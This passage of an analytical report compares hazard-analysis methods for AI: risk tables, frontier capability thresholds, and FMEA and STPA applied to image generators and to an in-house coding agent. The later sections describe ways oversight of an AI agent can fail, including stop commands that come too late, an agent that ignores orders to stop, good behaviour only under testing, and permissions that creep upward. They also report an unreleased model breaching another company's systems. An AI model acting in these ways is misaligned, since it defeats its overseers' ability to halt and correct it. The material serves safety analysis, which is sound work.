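The E rested entirely on what Codex could not do in 2022. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the Astra model can find and work out how to exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In one test led by experts, Astra turned flaws in a hardened browser into a complete attack. When the browser opened a web file, the attack escaped the sandbox meant to contain it and ran commands on the computer. In another test, which like the first was neither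 narrow nor tightly specified, Astra combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user full control of the machine.

Breaking into a browser is a different job from writing missile guidance software. An analyst might still call help with weapons improbable, for example because a weapon also needs hardware that is hard to get. But the analyst would need a new argument such as this one, because the reason Khlaaf and colleagues gave no longer holds.

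If an analyst now judged the probability to be D, the rating without controls would be 1D, which is undesirable. At C it would be 1C, and operations would have to stop. If the analyst still assumed that the controls reduce the severity to 3, the ratings would be 3D, which is acceptable with review, and 3C, which is undesirable. The unexplained drop in severity didn't affect the decision when the probability was E, but it would at D or C.

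Controls such as a cap on requests can also become less effective when a model needs fewer requests to succeed. OpenAI reports that Astra succeeded in running its own code on test targets much more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, while producing far less text.

Khlaaf and colleagues expected their ratings to change. They wrote that the weapons risk might grow as the model advanced, and their table calls for continuous evaluation of Codex's capabilities throughout the product's life. They also wanted to continue testing in real use and give each hazard a new index as evidence about the controls came in. However, they did not say which test result should reopen the rating. They could have written "1E, until a model can write a working program of several modules from a general description" in the row, since their tests already covered that ability. Without such a condition, the rating stays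 in force until someone thinks to check what it was based on.

A failed test is also weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that testers may give a model fewer attempts, less computing time or poorer tools than later users will. A single word in a request could decide whether Codex succeeded, so better-worded requests might have shown that it could do more. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, issued in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law, accordingly treats a one-time test result as a lower bound on what a model can do.

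A rating can now become outdated within weeks. On 7 August 2026, after a few days of new test results, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in Astra. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had them. Tests can become outdated too. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model turns known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen the material in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws.

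### Capability thresholds in 2026

"Critical" is a capability threshold, meaning a level of ability at which the developer must add safeguards. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. OpenAI requires stronger safeguards for such a model during development as well as before release.

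Leading developers' published frameworks centre on thresholds of this kind. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three capability areas. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* names them as biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It adds that OpenAI separately lists less understood risks, such as a model that copies itself or hides its abilities in tests. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe and new, and the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

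A threshold addresses the problem with the 1E rating by setting in advance which new ability will change the decision. But these frameworks cover a much narrower range of hazards than the Codex table. OpenAI's governance framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Its severe harms include more than 50 deaths, or a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. Copilot's tendency to copy bugs would rarely cause harm on that scale, although the 2022 table lists it as unacceptable before controls.

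Ziosi and colleagues object that a threshold uses capability as a stand-in for the likelihood and severity of harm. In US aviation, by comparison, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing must have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. Ziosi and colleagues also find that developers focus on what a model can do and tends to do, and pay less attention to its access and the setting in which people use it. A coding model that suggests one line at a time poses a different hazard from the same model with permission to run commands on a bank's servers. Engineers have older techniques for finding such hazards, including guided brainstorming with "what if" questions about timing or amounts, but Ziosi and colleagues warn that methods designed for bounded, predictable systems are harder to apply to general-purpose models.

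*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, compares 12 companies' frameworks with established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It found gaps in governance and also that the companies did poorly at identifying risks, with a median score of 16 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 32 per cent. Only Meta and xAI published concrete threat scenarios, and no company published severity or probability scores for its risks, although the Codex paper had done so for its sample hazards in 2022. The SaferAI scores cover what companies commit to in these documents, so their private practice may be better. The scores also predate the February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy.

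No company scored above 10 per cent on searching for kinds of risk that nobody has listed yet. The Codex table shows why such a search matters. In all three of its sample rows, the harm comes from people using code that the model wrote for them. By 2026 OpenAI also had to guard against a model that takes harmful action itself, with no malicious user involved. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The table would have needed a new row for this hazard, because updating the ratings in the existing three would not have revealed it.

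OpenAI has since answered some of the criticism. It states in its governance framework that it estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. Its published risk tiers describe capabilities but give no probabilities, so outsiders cannot use them to check those estimates. When OpenAI accepts a risk, it also records the foreseeable conditions under which its justification may no longer hold, a record the 1E rating lacked. It consults outside experts and governments about which risks to cover, but its account of how it identifies risks includes no step-by-step method for finding new ones.

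Developers also commit to repeating their tests. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the timing and frequency of evaluations as a feature these policies share. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI will consider updating the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, and must revise a report sooner if further training changes what the model can do. Astra's cyber rating changed in less than four weeks, so the requirement to revise early is likely to matter more than the six-month schedule.

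The thresholds can go out of date. Axios reports that OpenAI is rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* because models are approaching or reaching its critical thresholds, and most of the document dates from 2023. Critical is the framework's highest level, so once Astra reached it, OpenAI had no higher threshold to show that a later model was more dangerous.

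## An image generator examined by two methods

The Codex table rates hazards that somebody has already thought of, while FMEA and STPA are step-by-step procedures for finding hazards. *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) applied both procedures to text-to-image systems, which make pictures from written descriptions called prompts. Engineers developed the two methods for machines that can kill people. The researchers wanted to know whether the unaltered methods would also reveal social and ethical harm, such as demeaning stereotypes or a product that works well only for some groups of people.

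### Three stages and six analyses

People who carry out FMEA or STPA usually work for the company concerned and know its system well, but Rismani and colleagues first had to gather that knowledge. They held workshops with 15 professional artists from six countries, including filmmakers and curators, who already used text-to-image systems. They also interviewed eight industry experts who had developed, evaluated or released such systems, and read published documentation.

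The researchers then chose three stages to analyse. In data processing, engineers turn a large collection of pictures and captions into a training dataset. In integration, they build a product from the image model and two filters, one for prompts and one for finished pictures. In use, a filmmaker uses the product to prepare a storyboard for a client. Applying both methods to each stage gave six analyses. The lead author carried them out, spending about 10 to 12 hours on each, and three co-authors commented on drafts.

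None of the six analyses covers the image model's internals. Rismani and colleagues found it hard to divide such a model into components with separate functions, and they argue that an analyst can learn a lot from the processes around it.

### FMEA on the data filters

FMEA begins with a list of what each component or step is meant to do. For data processing, Rismani and colleagues took their list from the documentation of Parti, an image model from Google. It has six filters, which remove:

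- records marked as sensitive
- text that is not in English
- adult images
- text associated with adult content
- pairs in which the caption does not match the picture well
- text that consists mostly of numbers

Next, the analyst works out how each step could go wrong. A filter can do nothing, catch too little, catch too much, or do something nobody intended. Going through the six filters this way produced 22 failure modes.

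For each failure mode, the analyst writes down the effect and scores its severity from 1 to 10. The analyst then names a cause and scores how likely it is to occur, then names a control, meaning a way to notice the failure, and scores detection. A detection score of 1 means people will almost certainly notice the failure, and 10 means they almost certainly won't. This can confuse newcomers because a high score is bad. Multiplying the three scores gives the risk priority number, or RPN, and the team works on the failure modes with the highest RPNs first.

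The study gives these scores for the filter that removes sensitive records.

| Failure mode | Cause | Control | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sensitive data is removed | Nobody required the filter | Model team checks before training that filtering took place | 10 | 4 | 2 | 80 |
| Some sensitive data gets through | Wrong threshold | Model team watches the model's output for sensitive data | 9 | 7 | 5 | 315 |
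| Harmless data is removed too | Wrong threshold | Model team watches how much the filter removes | 8 | 7 | 2 | 112 |

In the first two rows, the finished model might reproduce someone's private information. In the last row, the dataset might be too small to train a good model.

Of the 22 failure modes, 10 concerned the quality of the pictures or how well they matched the prompt, and 12 had clear social or ethical implications. Researchers had already documented some of them, such as adult-content filters that miss much of what they should catch. Rismani and colleagues believed that one had received little or no public discussion, namely that the filter for non-English text might delete English words that are new or used only by certain social groups. New words often come from marginalised groups, so artists from those groups could find that the product does not recognise words in their prompts.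 An FMEA is well suited to finding such problems because the analyst has to trace how the failure of even an unremarkable step, such as a language check, would affect people.

### Why the risk priority number misleads

In the table above, the missing filter has the highest severity but the lowest RPN, below even that of a filter that throws away too much harmless data. Its RPN is low because of its detection score of 2, which assumes that the model team checks before training that somebody has filtered the data. If the detection score were 8, the RPN would be 320, the highest in the table.

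The score of 2 is doubtful. The failure in that row occurs because nobody required the filter, and a team that never received the requirement might not know to check for it. The same omission could then both produce the failure and disable the control. This is a common cause, like the ones that defeat two safeguards in a fault tree, but it cannot be recorded in the three scores.

Another problem with multiplying the scores is that very different failures can get the same number. Suppose one filter occasionally lets through identifiable medical photographs, with scores of 9 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 5 for detection. Another often discards useful pictures because their captions contain many numbers, and it scores 3, 6 and 5. With these illustrative scores, both failures come to 90 (9 × 2 × 5 and 3 × 6 × 5), so the team would treat them as equally urgent. In a higher-stakes example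 from Quality Digest (2020), a defect that can kill the customer but that inspectors nearly always catch scores 240 (10 × 8 × 3), as does a minor annoyance that they rarely catch (3 × 8 × 10).

The scores are ranks, as in the Codex table, so their product has no clear meaning. Wheeler (2011), in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, a column for Quality Digest, points out that only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur. These 120 values are unevenly spaced, with none between 900 and 1,000. Raising the severity from 9 to 10 adds one point to the RPN if the other two scores are 1, and 100 points if they are both 10.

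The occurrence score is doubtful for software even before anyone multiplies it. Khlaaf's objection to giving AI a failure rate applies here, because a filter with the wrong threshold mishandles the same kinds of record every time. The 7 in the table can only be a guess at how likely the team is to choose a bad threshold.

The car industry has used FMEA since the late 1960s but no longer recommends the RPN. Its current handbook, published jointly in 2019 by the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG) in the United States and the German carmakers' association, VDA, replaces the RPN with "action priority" (AIAG, 2019). The team still gives three scores, but it looks up the combination in a table to find whether the priority is high, medium or low. The table gives the most weight to severity, then to occurrence and then to detection. According to *FMEA AP (Action Priority)*, a help page from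 the software vendor Relyence, when the priority is high the team must either recommend an action or document why the existing controls are acceptable. AIAG's *(FMEA) Failure Mode & Effects Analysis* lists General Motors, Ford, BMW and Volkswagen among the companies that accept the handbook. The engineering standards body SAE International also introduced action priority in *J1739* (2021).

Rismani and colleagues took their scoring scales from a 2019 publication about this handbook but still calculated RPNs. This weakens their ranking of the failure modes but not the list itself, because analysts identify failure modes before scoring them. A car engineer using the old method would not have ignored the missing filter either. According to Quality Digest, that method required attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its RPN.

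Action priority removes the multiplication, but it still depends on somebody's judgement of severity and gives that judgement more influence. At the integration stage, the study gives a severity of 6 to a prompt filter that accepts inappropriate prompts and 7 to one that rejects harmless prompts. An artist might agree with that ranking, but a child-protection officer would probably reverse it.

### STPA on the same filters

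An STPA starts by identifying what people could lose. The artists in the workshops valued creativity, access for many kinds of artist, efficiency and their own reputations. The experts wanted a product that made appropriate, good-quality pictures for a diverse range of users and did not embarrass the company. Rismani and colleagues turned these values into six losses: creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency, quality and reputation.

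They then named three hazards for the data-processing stage. The system might create a training dataset that has low-quality text-image pairs, contains harmful content, or lacks diversity. They linked each hazard to the losses it could lead to. Harmful content, for example, could lead to a loss of product accessibility, quality and reputation.

The six losses do not include loss of privacy, even though one of the six filters exists to remove sensitive data. People whose pictures and personal details end up in a dataset did not take part in the workshops or interviews in that capacity, and the analysis treats a leak of their data mainly as harmful content that damages the product or its makers. An analyst working only from these losses could undervalue the filter that protects those people. FMEA takes the filter's purpose as given rather than starting from a list of losses, so the sensitive-data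 filter got its own rows.

The next step in STPA is to draw a control diagram. A controller is a person, team or program that constrains what something else does. Its instructions, called control actions, run down the page, and feedback about their results runs back up. In the diagram for data processing, the responsible ML team (staff who work on the ethics of machine learning) sets requirements for the product team. The product team designs the filters and chooses their thresholds, and the automated filters act on the data. Rismani and colleagues analysed four control actions: setting requirements for filtering, setting requirements for the dataset's properties, designing new filters and selecting thresholds.

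Lawyers had also come up in the interviews as a source of privacy and copyright requirements. The diagram has no separate controller for the lawyers because the analysis assumes that the responsible ML team handles legal matters. An analyst working from this diagram could easily overlook the possibility that the lawyers tell that team about a new privacy rule too late.

With the diagram in place, the analyst takes each instruction and considers how it could create a hazard. An instruction can be unsafe because a controller:

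- does not give it
- gives it when it is wrong or harmful
- gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order
- stops it too soon or continues it for too long

The last possibility applies only to instructions that continue over time. The instruction "set requirements for data filtering" is badly timed if, for example, the responsible ML team delivers the requirements too late for the product team to build the necessary filters. Rismani and colleagues link this unsafe control action to all three hazards. In another unsafe control action, the product team designs a language filter that removes so much text that the dataset becomes too small. They found 22 unsafe control actions at this stage.

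The final step is to write loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe control action could come about. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) give an example for the image generator in which a filter is badly designed because the analyst responsible for safety requirements did not have time to review the dataset before launch. They also found no feedback from the data scientists to that analyst, who knew what the data should look like but would never learn what it actually looked like. A better filter would not solve this problem, because the fault is in how the teams work together. They suggest that somebody may need to approve the quality of the dataset before engineers train a model on it.

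### What each method found

The numbers of findings are close at every stage.

| Stage | FMEA: failure modes | STPA: unsafe control actions | An example from FMEA | An example from STPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data processing | 22 | 22 | The sensitive-data filter also removes harmless data | Filtering requirements arrive too late |
| Integration | 14 | 16 | The prompt filter fails on Arabic written in Latin letters | A new prompt filter is not ready for launch |
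| Use | 11 | 9 | The artist finds only a few suitable pictures | The client states the requirements late |

Both columns add up to 47, but the totals are weak evidence of which method is more thorough. Rismani and colleagues describe most of these lists as non-exhaustive, and an analyst can always split one entry into two.

FMEA and STPA each showed that a language filter may delete new English words, but only STPA showed that the safety requirements could reach the product team too late. FMEA came close, since its table lists "nobody required the filter" as a cause, but the analyst recorded that cause and moved on to the score. In the STPA diagram, the team that should have set the requirement had its own box, and the analyst had to consider what would happen if that team's instruction was missing, wrong or late.

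An FMEA could have produced the same finding if the analyst had listed "agree on the filtering requirements" as a step before the six filters. STPA's advantage is that the analyst can hardly draw a control diagram without asking who gives instructions to whom. Its weakness is that the same diagram shows all the automated filtering as one box, so the analyst doesn't have to consider each of the six filters separately, as they would in an FMEA.

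The STPA revealed another gap between teams at the integration stage. The product team adjusts the image model but does not see the results from the picture filter, which belongs to the responsible ML team. If the filter blocked a large share of the pictures of some group of people, the product team could not tell that its model needed to change. Rismani and colleagues note that problems like this rarely appear in the research literature because companies keep their internal processes confidential.

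The comparison is less even at the third stage. The filmmaker's work has seven steps, from brainstorming ideas to revising the storyboard after the client's comments. The FMEA covered only the middle three, in which the filmmaker enters prompts, the system generates pictures and the filmmaker selects some of them. The STPA included the client and the audience. The FMEA left out the steps involving the client, so it is not surprising that only the STPA has an entry for a client who states the requirements late.

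The third stage also shows how much FMEA depends on knowing what counts as a failure. One of its 11 failure modes is that the artist selects a picture that could harm a particular audience. Rismani and colleagues point out that whether this is a failure depends on the artist's intent, because some political art is meant to provoke. STPA defines the hazard as a video that spreads false and harmful information, so it doesn't depend on the artist's intent, but somebody still has to decide what is harmful.

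Rismani and colleagues recommend that different people carry out the two analyses. The people in charge of a process, such as data filtering, can carry out an FMEA of it because they know its steps. STPA is better suited to someone who can see how the teams and models fit together. The researchers would start the STPA earlier, since changing how the parts of a system interact is often harder than changing one part.

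### Limits of the comparison

Rismani and colleagues repeatedly call their analyses illustrative. Four of them had used FMEA or STPA in training or in industry, but none had ten years' experience in safety engineering. The artists and experts provided information but did not take part in the analyses. The study covers only one kind of product. Choosing different stages or making a mistake in the description of the system would have changed the results.

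One person carried out both methods, which also makes the results harder to interpret. Once the lead author had thought of the language filter in one analysis, they could reuse the idea in the other, so the shared finding may reflect the analyst's memory as much as the two methods. A fairer test would give the same description of the system to separate teams, some using FMEA and others STPA, and compare their lists.

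The study does not establish which of the findings are correct. Rismani and colleagues checked their lists against published research and media reports, and counted a problem as known if it appeared there and possibly new if it did not. This check could not reveal whether an entry describes something that never happens. They also did not test whether a real language filter deletes new English words. A fairly simple test would be to run the filter on captions that contain recent slang and count how many it removes.

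Readers cannot fully check the comparison either. The appendix table that should list all 22 unsafe control actions for data processing instead repeats the list for integration, which has only 8 of its 16 reported entries. The main text includes the finding about late requirements, but most of the other data processing entries are missing.

### What practitioners thought of the methods

Earlier interviews with people who do this work suggest that the late requirements are at least plausible. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies between June and August 2022. Ethicists and social scientists often identified the risks, but they worked outside the product teams that would have to fix them. Those teams were rewarded for launching products. One ethics analyst said that product teams could be hard to persuade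 "because they just want to launch the product".

The interviewer introduced each method in about five minutes, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, and then discussed it for about ten. The practitioners liked that both methods would add structure to work many of them did case by case. Several already did something like FMEA. STPA was less familiar, but the practitioners appreciated that it starts from harm to people and includes those people in the model.

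Some of them objected that FMEA has no systematic way of considering how people interact with an AI system. One research scientist doubted that anyone could list the functions of a large model, because they are spread across the network without clear boundaries. Another said it is hard to put a probability on an ethical risk, since "you don't know if it's 10% likely, 90% likely", which is a problem for any FMEA that relies on occurrence scores. An ethicist warned that the arrows in an STPA diagram simplify the social relationships they represent and will always leave something out.

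Others doubted that their companies would adopt either method. A product manager thought the methods were very far from existing engineering culture and that companies would have to change their incentives. STPA in particular would require several teams to cooperate, and some practitioners wanted concrete evidence that it worked before trying it.

These are first impressions from people without expertise in safety engineering. They show that practitioners want a procedure and would find one hard to introduce, but a 15-minute conversation about each method cannot show whether it would make a product safer. Neither method would settle whether anyone should build the product in the first place. Rismani and colleagues give the example of software that classifies people by gender, which FMEA or STPA might make slightly safer without resolving that question.

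### PHASE, a version of STPA for AI

After comparing the two methods, Rismani continued with STPA. The 2024 paper with Dobbe and Moon presents PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), a guideline for applying STPA to machine learning. The paper draws on three cases: a Dutch early-warning model for sepsis in premature babies, a Canadian project to let a learning algorithm set insulin doses, and the image generator. None of these systems is an agent, though other researchers have since applied STPA to agents.

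PHASE keeps the four steps but changes what the analyst looks for. Losses include social harms, such as loss of privacy or justice, as well as injuries and poor performance. Under its guideline, analysts consult regulations and an existing list of social harms when they choose losses, which could have shown that the 2023 study left out loss of privacy. One of the guideline's own examples is a training dataset that has not been anonymized. Even so, the list of losses for the image generator in the 2024 paper is the same as in the 2023 study and still omits privacy.

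The analyst also draws the system boundary to include how people develop and use the model, not just the model itself. Developers have little direct control over what a model learns, so an analyst who looked only at the model would have few instructions to examine.

The sepsis case shows why the control diagram may need more than one version. If doctors are free to ignore the model's alarms, the doctor is the controller and an alarm is feedback. If the hospital requires doctors to use the system, its alarms constrain what they do, so the system becomes a controller at the top of the diagram. A false alarm is then an unsafe control action as well as bad information. Doctors who get too many alarms may also start to ignore them, which makes missing a real infection more likely. A test of the model on its own might show acceptable accuracy without revealing these problems.

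In the last step, PHASE adds a loss scenario that STPA analysts do not usually consider, in which a model's abilities change after the analysis. Retraining, an update or a wider range of uses can make the existing safeguards outdated, as happened with the Codex team's 1E rating. An analyst using PHASE can consider this possibility from the start but cannot use the guideline to predict which new abilities will appear.

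Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that control and feedback arrows represent joint decisions and informal influence poorly. Two analysts may also draw different diagrams of the same system, so the researchers suggest having several people do the analysis and comparing the results. They tried an early version of the guideline with students on a graduate course and revised it after the students commented. Testing it in a class can show whether the guideline is understandable, but not whether analysts who follow it find more hazards in a real product.

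### STPA at Google

The best evidence on practical use comes from Google's site reliability engineers, who keep the company's online services running. Google says its STPA training began in 2021 with a class of 40 employees. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024) explains the method through a 2021 outage.

Google gives many of its internal services a quota of computing resources. A program reduces the quota of any service that consistently uses less than its share. In STPA terms, the program is a controller, and reducing a quota is an instruction. The instruction is unsafe if it takes away resources that the service needs. Four kinds of scenario could lead to such a shortage:

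- the program makes a wrong decision
- it receives wrong feedback or none
- its instruction does not reach the quota system
- the quota system does not carry out the instruction properly

In 2021, the program received an incorrect figure for a critical service's resource use. It worked as designed and calculated a quota far below what the service needed. The system delayed the reduction for several weeks so that somebody could step in, but it did not notify anyone. When the reduction took effect, it caused a significant outage.

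The system had been in a hazardous state for weeks before anyone suffered a loss, and Google could have used that time to prevent the outage if somebody had known to look. Engineers had paid close attention to how the program calculated new quotas, but less to the usage figures it relied on. Falzone and Treynor Sloss report that this is common at Google, where engineers often understand the path of feedback less well than the path of instructions. The image generator had the same weakness, because its product team never saw the results of the picture filter.

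Falzone and Treynor Sloss say that each analysis takes engineer-weeks of work and that Google has found hundreds of scenarios in some of its most complex systems, which engineers addressed with a mix of quick repairs and planned redesign. That is several times the 10 to 12 hours that Rismani and colleagues spent on each analysis, which suggests that a working system requires much more detail. In Klein's *Mapping a Better Future with STPA*, an engineer on Google Maps says that STPA found critical design flaws that traditional methods had missed and saved months of rework. Google has kept using the method, but employees on its podcast *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein* describe adapting the "pure" form to make it more practical for commercial software. In March 2026, Thomas, Klein and Holthaus were teaching workshop participants to draw control diagrams for software outages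 (*STPA Hazard Analysis Practice*, 2026).

All of this comes from people who use or teach STPA and want others to adopt it. Falzone and Treynor Sloss do not compare the number of outages before and after using STPA, or between teams that used it and teams that didn't, so they do not show that identifying scenarios on paper prevented outages. Their evidence does show that a large technology company considers the method worth weeks of its engineers' time, which answers some of the doubts practitioners had in 2022.

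It is weaker evidence about AI products. Google's engineers can measure how much computing power a service needs and check whether a quota is below that amount. The safety requirement for an image filter is harder to state, because artists, product teams and the people in the pictures may disagree about which images are harmful.

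## A coding agent at work inside an AI company

AI companies let their own models write and change the software the companies run on. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (June 2026), Carlucci, Fillingham, Walpole and Kryś examined such a coding agent with STPA and two related methods, STECA and FRAM. They based a generic company on public documents, including safety frameworks and risk reports from Anthropic and OpenAI, so their findings do not describe any one developer.

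"Loss of control" has a much narrower meaning here than in Barrett and Baum's fault tree for superintelligence. It means that people cannot reliably constrain, check, reverse or halt AI's changes to a company's code, infrastructure or tests in time to prevent serious harm. An ordinary coding agent could cause this, and the company might later regain control.

The imagined company restricts access to sensitive resources, limits the commands the agent can run, monitors its work, has people review code before it enters the shared codebase, and gives staff a way to report worrying behaviour. Carlucci and colleagues wanted to know which risks would remain despite these precautions.

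The analysis lists six losses and concentrates on two: the loss of proprietary information and the loss of human control over infrastructure or code. All six are losses to the company, so harm to the public counts only when it affects the company's reputation, revenue or legal standing. Treating society as a separate, larger system keeps the analysis manageable, but it leaves out direct harm to the public. The list of losses for the image generator had a similar weakness because it left out privacy.

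### The case against component-failure methods

Carlucci and colleagues considered fault trees, event trees, bow-tie diagrams and FMEA before choosing other methods. They object that these four methods focus on parts that fail, so an analyst can miss hazards that arise from interactions between working parts. They add that the tree and bow-tie diagrams assume a clear triggering event, which may not exist if control is lost gradually.

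Fault trees can include causes other than broken parts, so the objection about failed parts is too strong for them. An analyst could put "the stop command comes too late" into a tree, with an OR gate below it joining "the approval procedure is slow" and "the alert is delayed". But the analyst has to think of the delay unprompted, whereas STPA includes a question about timing for every instruction. The objection about triggering events is stronger, because if reviewers become slightly less careful each month, no obvious moment can be marked as an event.

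They also set aside HAZOP (hazard and operability study), in which a team goes through a process step by step and considers deviations such as "more", "less" or "late", partly because it assumes a clear design intent rather than an adversary. That is a poor reason to prefer FRAM, since they say it also assumes that nobody is working against the safeguards.

They also did not try the rejected methods on the same company, so we can't tell from the study what those methods would have missed. An FMEA might have added detail, because their STPA diagram puts all monitoring and oversight in one box, just as the image generator's diagram put all its filters in one box.

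Carlucci and colleagues separately argue against estimating the probability of loss of control, because there is no established set of steps leading to it, there have been no past catastrophes, and tests of what models tend to do are too immature to supply the inputs. For a cyberattack, by contrast, analysts can estimate the risk by splitting the attack into known steps and using records of past attacks.

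A later paper weakens part of this argument. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, models an agent's work as a series of attempts. After each attempt the agent has completed the task, stopped safely or acted outside its approved limits, or else it tries again. Suppose the task is impossible within those limits, nobody intervenes and the chances stay the same at every attempt. If *e* is the chance per attempt of overstepping and *g* the chance of stopping safely, an agent with unlimited attempts will eventually overstep with probability

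e / (e + g)

With illustrative values of 1 per cent for *e* and 3 per cent for *g*, the result is 25 per cent. Training the agent to give up more easily would lower this figure even if *e* stayed the same.

So at least some losses of control can be split into measurable steps. Bouke found 22 reports of smaller incidents from January 2025 to September 2026, but none of the 102 safety evaluations from the same period reported all the data needed to use the model. Carlucci and colleagues were therefore right that outsiders could not yet produce sound numbers. For everyday overstepping, the obstacle is missing records, so a developer with its own logs could try to produce those numbers. For a catastrophe, there is still no past rate on which to base an estimate.

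### From a loss to a late stop command

The STPA diagram has three controllers: a safety and security oversight team, a software engineer and the coding agent. The codebase is at the bottom. The engineer and the agent are also controlled by others. The three controllers can give seven kinds of instruction in total, and Carlucci and colleagues checked each one for the ways an instruction can become unsafe.

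| Stage of the analysis | Finding |
|---|---|
| Loss | People lose control over the company's infrastructure or code |
| Hazard | The safeguards do not match the model's actual abilities or autonomy |
| Instruction | The oversight team stops a running copy of the agent |
| Unsafe control action | The team stops it only after it has produced harmful output |
| Possible causes | The procedure for stopping it is slow, or feedback reaches the team late |

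Suppose two managers must approve stopping a coding agent, which usually takes them 20 minutes. An older model that waits for an engineer's reply every few minutes can do little in that time, but a newer one that works alone for hours might make dozens of changes. The procedure is now too slow for the model, even though nothing has broken and the managers are as quick as before.

The two causes need different fixes. If the procedure is slow, the oversight team already knows about the problem and is waiting for permission, so the company could let the person on duty stop the agent first and explain afterwards. If feedback is late, the team does not know there is anything to stop, so faster permission would not help.

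In their full table, Carlucci and colleagues trace the same late stop to two more causes. The warning may be buried among routine messages, or other automated systems may have picked up the harmful output before the stop arrived. In the second case, even an immediate stop would be too late, because the code is already in use elsewhere and somebody has to find and reverse it. One of their constraints covers this situation by requiring the company, if losses have occurred, to halt the model, audit what it did, repair the harm and keep the model off until somebody has checked the safeguards against its demonstrated abilities.

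Stopping the agent too readily is also dangerous. The table includes a stop that interrupts an operation halfway and leaves the system corrupted, and false alarms that make staff less willing to obey the next stop command. A company that lets the person on duty stop the agent at their own discretion would need to plan for both.

Some of the links in the table are debatable. For example, a late stop command seems to fit better with another of the study's eight hazards, that the agent works faster than its overseers can detect problems and intervene. Carlucci and colleagues do not connect the two.

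### A checklist of causes

Finding the causes of an unsafe instruction is the most open-ended step of STPA, since an analyst can always think of another cause. Steve Barrett (not the Barrett of the superintelligence fault tree) and colleagues wrote a checklist for this step in December 2025. They took a simple loop in which a person controls a process that contains an AI, and considered how each part of the loop could contribute to a loss of control. The last column below gives hypothetical examples of these causes for the coding agent.

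| Part of the loop | Causes on the checklist | Example at the coding company |
|---|---|---|
| How the controller decides | Limits are missing, outdated or relaxed too soon; the controller depends on the AI or is too slow | Managers put off a stop because a product launch depends on the agent |
| What the controller believes | The controller misjudges the AI's abilities or goals, or the AI behaved well only because it was being tested | The team sets permissions for a weaker model than the one it has |
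| The process that contains the AI | The AI obeys only the instructions that suit its own goals | The agent finishes its task after an order to stop |
| Channels for instructions and feedback | An instruction or report is wrong, missing or late, or the AI disputes who sent it | A warning waits in a queue |

Analysts carry out STPA as usual, then use the checklist for ideas when they look for causes. The checklist has a blank where they fill in the hazard. They can also use it in reverse, starting from a characteristic of AI such as deception and looking for the problems it could cause. Barrett and colleagues think this would suit people who design safeguards or regulations.

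The least obvious entry is that an AI might refuse an instruction because it understands the system better than the controller does and sees that obeying would create a hazard. The refusal might prevent harm that time, but the controller would still have lost the ability to direct the system.

Barrett and colleagues tried the checklist on an imaginary intelligence agency whose AI reads chat messages and flags bomb plots. They found, for example, that staff might check a sample of the AI's decisions but miscalculate its error rate, and so fail to correct the AI. Adding a new keyword might also change the AI's behaviour in ways the staff did not expect. They report that the checklist was easy to apply, but they had written it themselves and did not compare their results with an analysis done without it.

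The checklist also leaves out groups of agents, AI that helps the human controller, and AI that acts as a controller itself. The company uses AI to review code and monitor the agent, so an analyst would need further prompts to cover those uses.

### Missing controllers in the published plans

STECA (systems-theoretic early concept analysis), which Fleming set out in a 2015 MIT thesis, applies the same ideas to a plan instead of a finished system. The analyst starts from a description of how people intend to run the system. For each instruction, the analyst looks for which controller gives it, what it controls and how that controller learns the result. The analyst also checks whether anyone is responsible for each safety requirement and whether controllers who share a task coordinate, and counts anything the plan leaves out as a finding.

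AI developers do not publish such a description, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one from safety frameworks, risk reports and laws. They first used only these official sources and recorded what was missing. They did not count it as a gap if the sources omitted a practice that every software company follows. They then compared the resulting requirements with outside research, journalism and whistleblowers' accounts, and marked each one as supported, violated or unknown. They do not say how many fell into each group.

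The first pass produced about 50 gaps and inconsistencies among 21 control relationships. The published plans are fairly detailed about the tools that restrict the agent and the people who review its work, and much vaguer about who governs those tools. Four tasks have no named owner:

- maintaining the policy on what the model may access
- assessing catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of AI
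- pausing or restricting a model
- reporting incidents to the regulator

The plans also describe tools that enforce rules, such as a list of permitted commands, but don't specify who writes and updates the rules. Reviewers check changes one at a time, so permissions could grow a little with each change until the agent has far more access than anyone would have approved at once.

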